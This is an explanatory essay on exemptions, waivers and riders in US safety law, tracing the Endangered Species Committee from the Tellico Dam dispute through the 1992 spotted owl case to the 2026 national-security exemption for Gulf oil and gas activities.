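# Exemptions and waivers from safety laws: boards, emergency powers and legislative riders, and their use for AI

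## Why safety laws contain exemption procedures

Many laws that protect people or nature also allow exceptions to their own requirements. A minister may suspend a rule in an emergency, a board may let one project go ahead, or a legislature may vote to exempt a particular dam. Such provisions are about as old as federal environmental law in the United States, and legislators have recently begun to write them into rules on artificial intelligence. People use the terms for these provisions loosely, so they need defining.

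A *safety statute* is a law that forbids an activity, or sets conditions on it, to prevent harm to people, species or the environment. One example is the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, which bars federal agencies from projects that threaten a listed species with extinction.

An *exemption* is a decision that a legal requirement does not apply to a named project, product or class of activities. On 31 March 2026 a committee of senior US officials granted one to oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

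A *waiver* is a decision by an official or body not to apply a requirement that would otherwise be binding, usually for a limited time. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) gives the example of American grain exports, which require an official inspection unless the Secretary of Agriculture waives it in an emergency.

A *rider* is a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject, often one that must pass. *Saying What the Law Isn't* (Bowers, 2010) recounts how Congress used a spending bill in 1995 to exempt a logging programme in the Pacific Northwest from environmental laws and court challenges, without holding hearings on it.

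A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a regulator waives or modifies some rules for a limited time so that firms can test products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since copied the model for AI.

These devices differ mainly in who decides, and when. Sometimes the legislature itself names the project or category of activity that is exempt. In other cases it leaves the decision to an official or to an *exemption board*, a group of officials with power to grant exemptions or waivers case by case. Bowers also distinguishes internal provisions, which allow exemptions only from the statute they belong to, from external ones, which allow exemptions from other laws as well.

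A waiver differs from lax enforcement in that its holder, as Barron and Rakoff point out, acts lawfully for as long as the waiver lasts. If an agency merely declines to prosecute, the conduct remains illegal, and the agency can change its mind until the time limit for bringing a case runs out.

### The Tellico Dam

The best-known exemption board exists because of a fish, the snail darter. In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the US government, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, discovered the snail darter, a three-inch perch, in the river. About four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 of the Act ordered every federal agency to ensure that nothing it authorised, funded or carried out would jeopardise the continued existence of an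 endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The Secretary of the Interior listed the snail darter as endangered in October 1975, having concluded that it apparently lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood.

Opponents of the dam sued in February 1976. The trial court found it highly probable that closing the gates would jeopardise the fish, but refused to stop the work. The project was about 80 per cent complete, abandoning it would waste some $53 million of the $78 million already spent, and Congress had kept funding it despite knowing about the problem. The court reasoned that, if the plaintiffs were right, a judge would have to stop a finished dam from being filled even if an endangered species were found in the river only the day before.

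The appeals court reversed that decision in January 1977. It held that judges are poorly equipped to decide how much money must go into a dam before its value exceeds that of a species, and that their task was to preserve the status quo so that the political branches could decide. The injunction would last until Congress exempted Tellico by legislation, the fish came off the endangered list, or the government redrew the fish's critical habitat.

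In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three. In the Court's opinion, which Justia reproduces, Chief Justice Warren Burger conceded that it may seem curious for a small fish to stop a virtually completed dam on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, but he wrote that the wording of section 7 "admits of no exception." He also relied on Congress's removal of a qualification from the final Act. The 1966 law on endangered species had required agencies to preserve habitats only so far as this was practicable and consistent with their primary purposes, and every bill introduced in 1973 had a similar qualification. The final Act did contain a few limited hardship exemptions, but none came close to covering Tellico.

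The TVA also argued that Congress had in effect exempted the dam by continuing to fund it. Appropriations committees had written in their reports that the Act should not block the project. The Court refused to treat a budget vote as an implied repeal, because legislators who vote for funds are entitled to assume that the money will be spent lawfully. Congress could still exempt the dam, but it would have to enact the exemption openly.

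Congress amended the Act less than five months after the ruling, by the count of a legal commentary on Mondaq, and created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad. The committee consists of senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. Five votes are enough to let a federal project proceed despite a *jeopardy finding*, the wildlife agencies' conclusion that the project is likely to threaten a listed species' continued existence. The committee refused to exempt the Tellico dam, and Congress then exempted it by statute in 1979, according to Erika Kranz and Andrew Mergen, two environmental lawyers at Harvard, in *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

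### The case for a way out

The oldest argument for an exemption procedure is that legislators cannot foresee every emergency. Bowers, who is generally critical of waivers, accepts this argument. She argues that if Congress tried to list every emergency in which a law should yield, it would miss some and suspend the law unnecessarily in others. She also accepts the argument that exemptions let the government act quickly. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, federal agencies used various means to avoid full compliance with environmental law while they shored up levees and restored infrastructure. Waiting for Congress to amend each statute would have taken too long.

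Her remaining argument in favour is expertise. The agency that administers a statute is well placed to notice when one of its terms does not work as intended. This supports only internal waivers, because officials who can suspend laws outside their own field may not understand what they are giving up.

Exemption procedures may also protect a law politically, because if a law allows no exceptions, one sufficiently absurd result could give its opponents the votes to repeal it. The events of 1978 fit this account. Section 7 had stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a three-inch fish, and Congress kept the prohibition but added a narrow exemption procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, applicants have rarely used the process in the nearly fifty years since, and before March 2026 the committee had last met in 1992.

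That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because we can't test whether section 7 would have survived 1978 without the committee. The Congressional Research Service also gives another explanation for why the committee has been used so rarely. Most federal actions never require formal consultation with the wildlife agencies. When they do, the agencies usually find no jeopardy or propose a *reasonable and prudent alternative*, meaning a feasible way to achieve the project's purpose without jeopardising the species. This leaves few conflicts for a board to settle. The flexibility that kept the Act workable may therefore have come mostly from the consultation process, with the exemption board as a reserve that was seldom needed.

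### The case against

Once an official can grant waivers, people with money at stake will ask for them. Bowers fears that interest groups will capture the agency that holds this power. Lobbyists also press legislators, but an agency head may be able to grant a waiver without persuading anyone else, while a legislator who gives way must still persuade a majority of colleagues, in public and through several stages.

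The official may also hear only one side. In one case Bowers describes, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Navy, and a federal court restricted the use of sonar in training off southern California. The Navy then turned to the Council on Environmental Quality, a body within the executive branch, which approved "alternative arrangements" in place of the usual environmental review. That body heard the Navy's arguments but not those of the group that had just won in court, and no rule required it to hear both. Bowers's greatest concern about waiver provisions is that some also restrict lawsuits, which would ordinarily give the losing side a chance to be heard.

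Environmental harms also tend to be distant, uncertain and hard to price, so they usually lose when weighed case by case against a military exercise or a completed investment. Legislators write a safety statute to do this weighing once, in general terms, before any particular project has defenders. A waiver reopens the question when the benefits of breaking the rule are most visible. This problem extends beyond wildlife law to any law whose main benefit is preventing accidents.

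Waivers can also lead those who must comply with a law to treat its requirements as negotiable. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, states that took federal education money had to bring all pupils up to a proficient standard by 2014, but the Secretary of Education could waive most of the Act's requirements. When Barron and Rakoff wrote, 38 states and Washington, D.C. had applied for waivers. The Department of Education had granted them to 33 of those states and to D.C., and had rejected one state. States with waivers got later or easier targets in return for accepting conditions that the Secretary had devised, such as standards for readiness for college and work. This may have been good education policy, but it made the statutory target a starting point for negotiation. A firm that expects the same treatment under a safety statute has less reason to spend money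 on compliance before negotiations start.

### Delegated waiver and its critics

Barron and Rakoff, who favour such powers, offer the fullest theory of them. They study laws in which Congress writes a complete rule and gives an agency the power to waive it. In the more familiar kind of delegation, Congress leaves a gap in the law and an agency fills it.

They place these powers on a scale from "little waiver", which handles exceptional cases and leaves the core of the statute alone, as with the grain inspections, to "big waiver", which lets an agency displace that core. A power is bigger if the agency can use it without first establishing particular facts, can apply it to other statutes, or can attach conditions that Congress never mentioned. They suggest that the waiver power in the REAL ID Act of 2005 may be the biggest in formal reach. The Secretary of Homeland Security used it to waive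 more than thirty federal statutes to build a fence on the Mexican border.

Defenders of waiver powers argue that the power to waive a law helps Congress to pass it. Legislators will commit to detailed rules they would otherwise avoid if they know that someone can correct a mistake. Divided parties can compromise more easily if the terms can be reversed, and an agency can update old statutes that a deadlocked Congress will never reopen.

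A written rule also provides a standard for judging the agency's waiver decisions. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a state may replace central parts of the federal health insurance scheme only if its own plan gives coverage at least as comprehensive and as affordable to a comparable number of residents, without adding to the federal deficit. This comparison constrains the agency more than an instruction to approve any good plan would. A similar test in a safety law would require anyone seeking an exemption to show that other measures provide equal protection, which is much harder than showing that the requirement is inconvenient.

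Barron and Rakoff also state the main objection to their own view. Congress can pass an ambitious law that it knows to be unworkable, take the credit, and leave the President to take the blame for suspending it. Congress's readiness to legislate, which Barron and Rakoff welcome, may then produce strict rules that nobody expects to be applied.

Sagy (2014), in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, supports big waiver but objects to Barron and Rakoff's justification for it. They build on James Landis, the leading theorist of the New Deal agencies, who argued for broad delegation on the grounds that administrators were experts. Faith in that expertise has since collapsed, as Barron and Rakoff themselves acknowledge. Sagy prefers to base big waiver on the work of Louis Jaffe, a later scholar, which he reads as treating regulation as a dialogue among the branches of government. If a waiver is justified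 because courts and legislators can respond to it, then a waiver that no court may review has lost much of its justification.

Greve and Parrish (2014), in *Administrative Law Without Congress*, are more hostile to broad waivers, which they see as a symptom of a legislature that no longer maintains its own laws, so that agencies improvise. Their leading example is the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, which Congress designed for conventional pollutants. The agency claimed new powers and combined them with a waiver that, in their view, the Act did not authorize.

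The criticism concerns waivers that go beyond what a statute allows, so it does not directly apply to an exemption clause that Congress has written and limited. If anything, it supports writing such a clause, because officials may waive a law's requirements even when the statute does not provide for exemptions.

A narrowly worded exemption can still be used broadly. A separate clause of the Endangered Species Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Barron and Rakoff class this clause as a "little waiver", meant for a special and probably rare contingency. The March 2026 exemption relied on that clause and covered exploration, development and production across the federal oil and gas programme in the Gulf, a change Kranz and Mergen compare to a safety valve becoming a blowout.

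Whether an exemption procedure makes an override easier or harder depends on how the override would otherwise happen. Winning five votes on a committee is easier than passing a new act of Congress, which is what the Supreme Court left Tellico's supporters with. But the usual route may be less demanding than a new act, such as a rider on a spending bill, a quiet decision not to enforce the law, or a waiver that no statute authorises. Getting an exemption from a board that has to hold a hearing, find that no reasonable alternative exists and defend its order in court could well be harder than any of these.

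## How an exemption board decides an application

Several officials handle an application for an exemption from the Endangered Species Act before the Endangered Species Committee votes on it. Congress set up the procedure in 1978 and revised it in 1982. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation* contains the text of the law. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* explains each step and recounts the six applications filed by then.

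The process can take 280 days. An applicant has 90 days to apply, a preliminary check takes up to 20 days, a hearing and report take up to 140, and the committee has 30 days to decide. The applicant and the responsible Secretary can agree to extend the time for the check and the report.

### Who may apply

Three kinds of applicant can ask for an exemption: the federal agency that wants to carry out, fund or authorise the project; the governor of the state where the project would take place; and a company or person whose federal permit an agency has refused mainly because of the ban on jeopardising species. Trade associations and politicians who merely favour a project cannot apply. This restriction ties every application to a specific project and to someone who must carry out the conditions. If an industry association could apply, it might seek an exemption for everything its members do.

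The rule mattered in Florida in 1986, when a consulting engineer applied for an exemption on behalf of a river authority that wanted to dredge a channel through manatee habitat. It is unclear whether he had permission to apply. Two weeks later the authority's board refused to endorse the application and asked to withdraw it. The engineer wrote back on his own stationery to try to keep the application open, but failed.

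An applicant also needs a jeopardy finding, which is a wildlife agency's conclusion that the project would jeopardise a species or damage its critical habitat. The agency behind the project must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the wildlife agency makes a jeopardy finding, it must also suggest any reasonable and prudent alternatives it can identify. This means that someone has worked out what harm the project would do, and whether a change such as building in a different season would avoid it, before a board can grant an exemption.

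Permit applicants have to wait longer. In 1979 the Pittston Company, which wanted to build an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, appealed against the refusal of a discharge permit and applied for an exemption at the same time. It felt it had to, because the Act set a deadline for exemption applications of 90 days after the refusal. Environmental groups sued, and a court held that the exemption process could not begin until the appeal had finished. Congress wrote this requirement into the Act in 1982. If a company could pursue both at once, it might win an exemption from a rule that the permitting agency then decided did not block its project.

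### The preliminary check

Applications go to the Secretary of the Interior or, for species the marine agency is responsible for, to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary publishes a summary, notifies the governors of affected states and then has 20 days to check that the applicant and the federal agency consulted in good faith and gave fair consideration to changes that would avoid jeopardy. They must also have completed any biological assessment the Act requires (a study of which listed species the project is likely to affect) and must not have made any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out an alternative. If they fail to meet any of these conditions, the Secretary must reject the application, and the applicant can challenge the rejection in court.

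The rule on committing resources arose from the Tellico dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Tennessee Valley Authority worked around the clock to finish the dam while others were still debating its future. The more it spent, the stronger the argument that stopping would be wasteful, which had persuaded the trial judge in *TVA v. Hill*. If developers could still get exemptions for nearly finished projects, they would have good reason to build quickly and apply late. Under the rule, a developer that builds too early loses its chance of an exemption.

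The good-faith requirement protects the consultation in a similar way. Without it, an agency that expected to win before the board could treat its talks with the wildlife agencies as a formality. But 20 days is a short time to judge whether months of talks were sincere, and the finding depends heavily on who makes it.

Until 1982 a separate review board considered applications first, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *16 U.S.C. · Chapter 35*. Congress then gave the job to the Secretary. When the Interior Department is responsible for the species, the Interior Secretary now screens the application, arranges the hearing, submits the report, chairs the committee and casts one of its votes. In 1991 the applicant was the Bureau of Land Management, an agency within the Interior Department, so Secretary Manuel Lujan was screening a request from his own staff. The Fish and Wildlife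 Service, which had found that the bureau's plans would jeopardise a species, also worked for him. A separate board would have taken longer, but it would not have been reviewing its own department's project.

### The hearing and the report

If the application passes the check, the Secretary must hold a formal hearing in consultation with the other committee members. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the executive branch, presides over it. Witnesses testify, outside groups can intervene, and the judge can subpoena records. Wildlife agency staff who took part in the consultation may testify but may not advise on the case.

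The applicant bears the burden of proof, and this was enough to end one application before its hearing. The Consolidated Grain and Barge Company wanted to build a dock at Mound City, Illinois, in the habitat of an endangered mussel. Its application passed the preliminary check in December 1985, but the company sent nobody to the judge's preparatory conference the following month. A lawyer for the landowner came, but he knew little about the case and had no witnesses.

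A hearing gives opponents a chance to test an applicant's claims. The environmental group in Bowers's sonar case never had that chance. The hearing also produces the evidence on which the committee must base its decision. Within 140 days of the preliminary check, the Secretary must send the committee a report on the alternatives and their benefits, the project's significance and the public interest, possible mitigation measures, and whether anyone has committed resources too early. The committee can call for more evidence and issue its own subpoenas.

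All the meetings and records are open to the public. Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, traces the official notices that preceded the committee's 1992 meeting. Over more than seven months, the government announced the application, the result of the preliminary check, the appointment of a judge, two rounds of hearings and the meeting itself. The notices included instructions for getting copies of the application and, later, of the Secretary's report. Opponents therefore knew which timber sales and species were at issue long before the vote. A board that had to announce only the date of its meeting would not have to give opponents this information.

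### The treaty veto

The committee may not consider an application if the Secretary of State certifies, within 60 days of the application and after a hearing, that the exemption and the project would violate a treaty or another international obligation. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a migratory bird protected by a treaty. The State Department has no seat on the committee, so without this veto a group of mainly domestic officials could put the country in breach of its agreements with Canada or Mexico.

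The Secretary of State may have to make this decision well before the report that fully describes the project is due. In the Oregon timber case, the State Department certified that no international agreement protected the owl from the proposed sales, and the application went ahead.

### The four criteria

Once the committee has the report, it must grant the exemption if at least five members agree on four points. First, the project must have no reasonable and prudent alternative. Second, its benefits must "clearly outweigh" those of other courses of action that would conserve the species or its habitat, and it must be in the public interest. Third, it must be of regional or national significance. Fourth, neither the agency nor the applicant may have made a forbidden commitment of resources. The committee decides this last point afresh after the preliminary check.

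The second criterion compares the project with alternatives that would leave the species alive, so nobody has to put a value on extinction. If the test were whether a project's benefits exceeded its harms, an applicant could set jobs and revenue against a loss that nobody knows how to measure.

The comparison also covers more alternatives than the first criterion does. Under the regulations that the Congressional Research Service summarises, a reasonable and prudent alternative must serve the purpose of the original project and lie within the agency's powers. The text of the Act does not put these limits on the "alternative courses of action" in the second criterion. On that reading, a board might find that there is no substitute for a reservoir and still refuse the exemption because of a different use for the valley.

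The significance test keeps the committee from risking a species for a minor convenience. How much it restrains an applicant depends on whether the committee judges projects together or one at a time. In 1992 Lujan examined 44 timber sales separately and found that eight were not regionally significant. If he had treated the sales as one programme, those eight might have passed the test because of the programme's overall importance.

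### Five votes out of seven

Six of the seven votes belong to federal officials: the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The President appoints the seventh voter, a person from the affected state, after considering the governor's recommendations. If a project affects several states, their representatives share the seventh vote.

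An exemption needs five votes, so three members can block it. The state's member would need two federal officials to join in. Because the law requires five votes rather than a share of those present, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Five members make a quorum, but if only five attend, a single objection defeats the application. Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026) lists six federal officials and no state representative as voting on the Gulf exemption in March 2026. With six people voting, two could have blocked an ordinary application.

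The five-vote rule is hard to meet if the seven members vote independently. If each is equally likely to vote for or against, an application would get at least five votes in 29 of the 128 possible combinations, or about 23 per cent of the time. It would get a simple majority of at least four half the time.

But the members are not independent in that sense. The President can dismiss all six federal officials, and he also appoints the state's representative. If he wants an exemption and his officials agree, he has one vote more than he needs even without the state's member. The rule is therefore a safeguard mainly when the administration is divided. Three doubtful members, perhaps the heads of the two environmental agencies and the state's representative, can stop a project that the rest of the government wants. To restrain a united administration, Congress would have had to give some seats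 to people the President does not choose.

Members must also vote in person. They can send representatives to do other work for the committee, but a representative can't vote or count towards the quorum for a vote. This rule takes some of six senior officials' time and requires each of them to take a public position on whether to risk a species. If deputies could vote, a cabinet secretary could let the exemption pass without publicly supporting it.

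### Conditions, duration and review

The committee can grant an ordinary exemption only if it requires mitigation measures, which reduce the harm the exemption permits. These can include breeding the species in captivity, moving it elsewhere, or buying and improving habitat. The applicant must pay for the measures, fund them at the same time as the rest of the project, and report on them every year until they are complete. Without this requirement, the public would have to pay to repair the damage, or nobody would repair it.

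One accounting rule favours the applicant. The project's budget must include the cost of mitigation, but officials leave that cost out when they compare the project's benefits with its costs. A project can therefore appear worthwhile even if the cost of mitigation would make its total costs exceed its benefits.

Waivers usually expire, but this exemption is permanent and covers every listed species that the project affects, including those the biological assessment missed, as long as an assessment was done. The exemption ends only if the Secretary finds that it would cause the extinction of a species that the earlier studies did not consider, and the committee then decides within 60 days that the exemption should not be permanent.

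The exemption covers the project, not the species, so the wildlife agencies still have to help the species recover. If a dam destroys part of its range, the remaining habitat matters more, and other projects there may face stricter scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this may deter governors from applying, because they have to consider everyone else in the state. It also attributes the small number of applications to mitigation payments that can last as long as the project, other laws that may still block the work, and many parties' reluctance to be seen publicly as favoring extinction.

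The last safeguard is judicial review. Anyone who meets the usual requirements for bringing a case has 90 days to ask a federal court of appeals, normally the one for the region where the project is, to review the committee's decision. The court relies on the record of the proceedings, including the hearing and the report, and can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Without this review, committee members could choose how far to follow the four criteria.

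### What the committee decided

The committee's first two cases followed a special timetable. Congress created the committee in November 1978 and ordered it to consider Tellico and a second dam, Grayrocks in Wyoming, within 90 days. If the committee missed the deadline, both projects would be exempt automatically. It voted on both on 23 January 1979.

The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, which would have been exempted if the members had failed to agree. Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, who chaired the committee, called the dam "ill-conceived and uneconomical" and regretted that people would credit a fish with stopping it. The committee had considered whether the dam was a good investment as well as whether it threatened the fish, and no court in the case had been free to consider the investment. Congress later exempted the dam, but the refusal is still the best evidence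 that a board of senior officials can turn down a powerful applicant.

Grayrocks was an easier case. The Fish and Wildlife Service had found that the dam would reduce the flow of the Platte River in Nebraska, where endangered whooping cranes rest during migration. In December 1978 the parties to a lawsuit over the dam agreed to limits on its operation and a permanent trust fund of $7.5 million for the cranes' habitat. The committee voted unanimously for an exemption and wrote similar terms into its order, including a cap on the project's annual water use and water releases at critical times. The exemption overrode very little, because the Service had already judged, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the settlement satisfied the Act.

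Only the third case, over logging in Oregon, went through the full ordinary procedure. The Bureau of Land Management planned to sell timber from old forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The government had listed the owl as threatened in 1990. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 52 of the planned sales, about a third of the total, would jeopardise the owl, and the bureau asked for exemptions for 44 of them.

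At the committee's meeting on 14 May 1992, Lujan proposed rejecting 31 of the 44 sales. Eleven of those had reasonable and prudent alternatives, twelve lay in critical habitat or in areas set aside for the owl's recovery, and eight failed the test of significance. After NOAA's administrator proposed stronger mitigation measures, the committee voted five to two to exempt the remaining 13, with the head of the EPA and Oregon's representative voting against. The 13 sales covered 88 million board-feet of timber and would have brought the bureau $30 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

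The criteria removed 70 per cent of the sales from a request that the chairman's own department had made. The final vote is harder to judge, because the exemption received exactly the five votes it needed and one of them may have resulted from pressure that the procedure was supposed to exclude.

Environmental groups challenged the exemption in June 1992. The bureau withdrew its request in April 1993, after a change of administration, and later dropped the sales. The court ruled on how the committee had to behave but never decided whether the exemption was lawful, so Mondaq's legal commentary goes too far in reporting that the committee's decision did not survive legal scrutiny.

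Published counts of the committee's work differ because they count different things. Mondaq counts three occasions on which the committee convened before 2026, one for each project. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, calls the March 2026 vote the fourth, also counting each project separately. The committee had voted on projects on only two days before then, because it decided both dams on the same day. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service counted six attempts and two exemptions. The six include the refinery, the Illinois dock and the Florida dredging, none of which reached the committee. KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) counts only one exemption that took effect, which must be Grayrocks, since the bureau abandoned the Oregon sales.

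### Private contacts with the White House

The lawsuit over the Oregon sales produced the only court ruling on how committee members must behave. Eight days before the vote, the Associated Press and Reuters, citing two anonymous sources in the administration, reported that White House officials had summoned at least three members and pressed them to support the exemption. A spokesman for Lujan replied that the conversations concerned general environmental policy and that nobody would dictate a member's vote.

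Victor Sher, the environmental groups' lead lawyer, later told the court that his own government sources had confirmed the reports and said the pressure might have changed at least one vote, which would have decided the outcome. According to Sher, drafts of NOAA's amendment had gone back and forth between the agency and the White House on the morning of the meeting. The groups asked the court to let them question officials and obtain documents.

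In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that such contacts, if they happened, were illegal. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, bars the people deciding certain cases and any "interested person outside the agency" from privately discussing the merits. The ban covers disputes that an agency must decide like a court, on a formal record and after an opportunity for a hearing. The court found that the committee's cases met these conditions. It also relied on a 1982 Senate report that described the committee as an administrative court of last resort.

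The government argued that the ban did not apply to the President because he had no more interest in the case than the general public and was not an outsider to a committee made up of his own officials. It also argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop him from guiding his subordinates. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the President, as head of the government, has an interest in every agency's proceedings, and that no private message is more likely to sway an official than one from him or his staff.

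On the second point, the judges relied on *Accardi*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1954 that the Attorney General could not dictate a decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, although he had appointed its members and could remove them. The Endangered Species Act likewise gave the decision to the committee, not the President. On the constitutional argument, the court held that a ban on private lobbying in such cases took no legitimate power away from the President.

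The judges also gave a practical reason. The Act lets the public attend the committee's meetings, take part in its hearings and read its records. Those rights would mean little if members could base decisions on undisclosed conversations. Opponents can't answer an argument they haven't heard, and a court can't properly review a decision if the record leaves out what persuaded the members.

The court did not decide whether any improper contact had taken place. The committee had neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the judges sent the case back for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who would establish what had happened and recommend a remedy. They refused to let the groups gather evidence through the appeals court. The bureau's withdrawal then ended the case before the court ruled on the other objections to the exemption.

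One of the three judges, Alfred Goodwin, agreed that the ban applied to White House staff but thought the court should not have extended it to the President. Nothing in the record suggested that President George H. W. Bush had contacted a member personally, and Goodwin thought the question raised serious constitutional problems. Another federal court of appeals could take his view, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind it.

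Even where the ruling applies, it restricts only private communication. A President can still say publicly that he wants an exemption, and the officials who vote on it still depend on him for their jobs. In 1992 William Reilly, the head of the EPA, and John Knauss, the head of NOAA, both attended White House meetings that Sher described as part of the pressure. Reilly then voted against the exemption, and Knauss voted for it. The exemption would have failed if any one of its supporters had voted against it.

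## When a national security finding replaces the board's judgment

In 1992 the members of the Endangered Species Committee could refuse an exemption, so it mattered whether the White House had pressed them. Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. No Secretary made such a finding until March 2026, when Pete Hegseth made one for oil and gas operations across the Gulf of Mexico.

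### One sentence of law

Section 7(j) applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter", meaning the Endangered Species Act. If the Secretary finds an exemption "necessary for reasons of national security", the committee "shall grant" it for "any agency action". That term includes anything a federal agency carries out, funds or authorises, so the clause covers private drilling under a federal permit as well as military exercises.

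The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not define "reasons of national security" or prescribe what the Secretary's finding must contain. The Secretary does not have to consult the wildlife agencies, compare alternatives or consider how many animals are left. His finding decides the outcome even though he has no seat on the committee.

Congress also left unclear how much of the ordinary procedure still applies after a finding. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service, in a passage Kranz quotes, assumed that the committee would still have to meet, receive the Interior Secretary's report and vote, although the result was certain. The public would then at least learn from the hearing and the report how the exemption might harm a species. In 2026 the government took the view that a finding also removes the need for the hearing and the report. The Gulf exemption took 18 days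 from finding to vote, whereas the ordinary procedure can take 280.

### The whale and the lawsuits

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, and scientists estimate that about 51 remain, according to KIOS. Its numbers fell by as much as 22 per cent after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The loss of a single breeding female could now drive the species to extinction, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's complaint against the exemption, *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026).

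In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service finished a *biological opinion*, the document that concludes a consultation, on the federal oil and gas programme in the Gulf. The programme covers about 95 million acres and includes leasing, construction, drilling and ship traffic. The Service concluded that the programme was likely to jeopardise Rice's whale because ships would strike the animals. It did not make the same finding for sperm whales, sea turtles or Gulf sturgeon.

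The Service also proposed a reasonable and prudent alternative, so the jeopardy finding did not stop production. Under it, the two Interior Department bureaus that regulate offshore drilling would create a platform for reporting whale sightings in real time and a protocol for how ships should respond. They would also assess the risk of collisions, develop technology to avoid them, submit the plans to outside experts and monitor the whales. On 13 March 2026, the day Hegseth signed his finding, one of the bureaus approved BP's plan to drill new deepwater wells at its Kaskida project. According to Kranz, the approval referred to the opinion and required its protective measures.

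By then both sides had sued over these opinions. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland had held that the previous opinion, from 2020, underestimated the risks to protected species. The court believed that precedent required it to vacate, or cancel, the opinion, which would remove companies' and officials' protection from penalties for accidentally harming protected animals. But it postponed the cancellation to give the Service time to write a new opinion, and production continued.

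Environmental groups challenged the new opinion as too weak in the same Maryland court within hours of its publication. Louisiana, the American Petroleum Institute and Chevron challenged it as too strict in Louisiana and won on 23 January 2026, when the judge sent the opinion back for revision but left it in force. Three days later, the Interior Department contacted the Department of Defense about the danger the litigation posed to Gulf production.

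### From the letter to the vote

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter to consider energy projects. In a later order, he asked for similar treatment of timber projects. Nobody applied for an exemption, so for more than a year the committee had nothing to decide. On the government's reading, a finding under section 7(j) solved this problem because it needed no applicant.

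On 13 March 2026 Hegseth wrote to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the committee's chairman, asking him to call a meeting as soon as practicable. Burgum's department announced the meeting on 16 March. The notice included a YouTube link for the public to watch and mentioned oil and gas activities in the Gulf, but it named no applicant, no species at risk and no reason for an exemption. Officials did not disclose that they were relying on national security until 25 March, in reply to a lawsuit.

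The six federal members met on 31 March, read prepared statements and voted unanimously for the exemption. They generally held that Hegseth's finding left them no discretion. The meeting lasted 15 minutes according to Kranz and Mergen, 17 according to NRDC, and 45 according to Courthouse News' *Extinction committee strips protections from rare Gulf whale*. The 1992 committee, by contrast, had a record from weeks of hearings to inform its decision.

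The order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), covers all exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf, for as long as those activities last. Agencies that approve the work no longer have to consult the wildlife agencies or avoid jeopardising a species, and operators do not break the Act if they harm protected animals while doing it. NRDC counts more than 2,000 active leases in the Gulf, on over 11 million acres, whereas the 1992 exemption covered 13 timber sales.

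### The government's case

Hegseth's reasons have more to do with the risk of lawsuits than with the effects on whales. The Department of War (2026), the administration's additional name for the Department of Defense, set them out in 103 numbered paragraphs. Federal waters in the Gulf produce roughly two million barrels of oil a day, or 15 per cent of US crude. If a court cancelled the biological opinions, regulators could not issue new approvals, existing ones would be in doubt, and companies would have to stop work or risk prosecution. The bureaus handle about 6,000 applications a year, and Hegseth considered it impossible to review each one separately for its effects on species.

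He then described the effects on the armed forces. Seven Gulf refineries supply fuel to 85 military bases, and some make specialised jet fuel. The refineries are built for the heavier, more sulphurous crude from offshore wells, so lighter oil from elsewhere would yield less diesel and jet fuel. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, estimated that losing Gulf crude would raise 2027 jet fuel prices to 28 to 37 per cent above its forecast. Russia and Iran would earn more from their own exports.

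Replacement supplies would fall far short. Hegseth wrote that Canada and Mexico could provide about 125,000 barrels a day and the national petroleum reserve about 625,000, yet he also gave 625,000 as the total for imports and the reserve together. The discrepancy hardly affects his argument, since either total is well below two million, but an opponent could have questioned it at a hearing.

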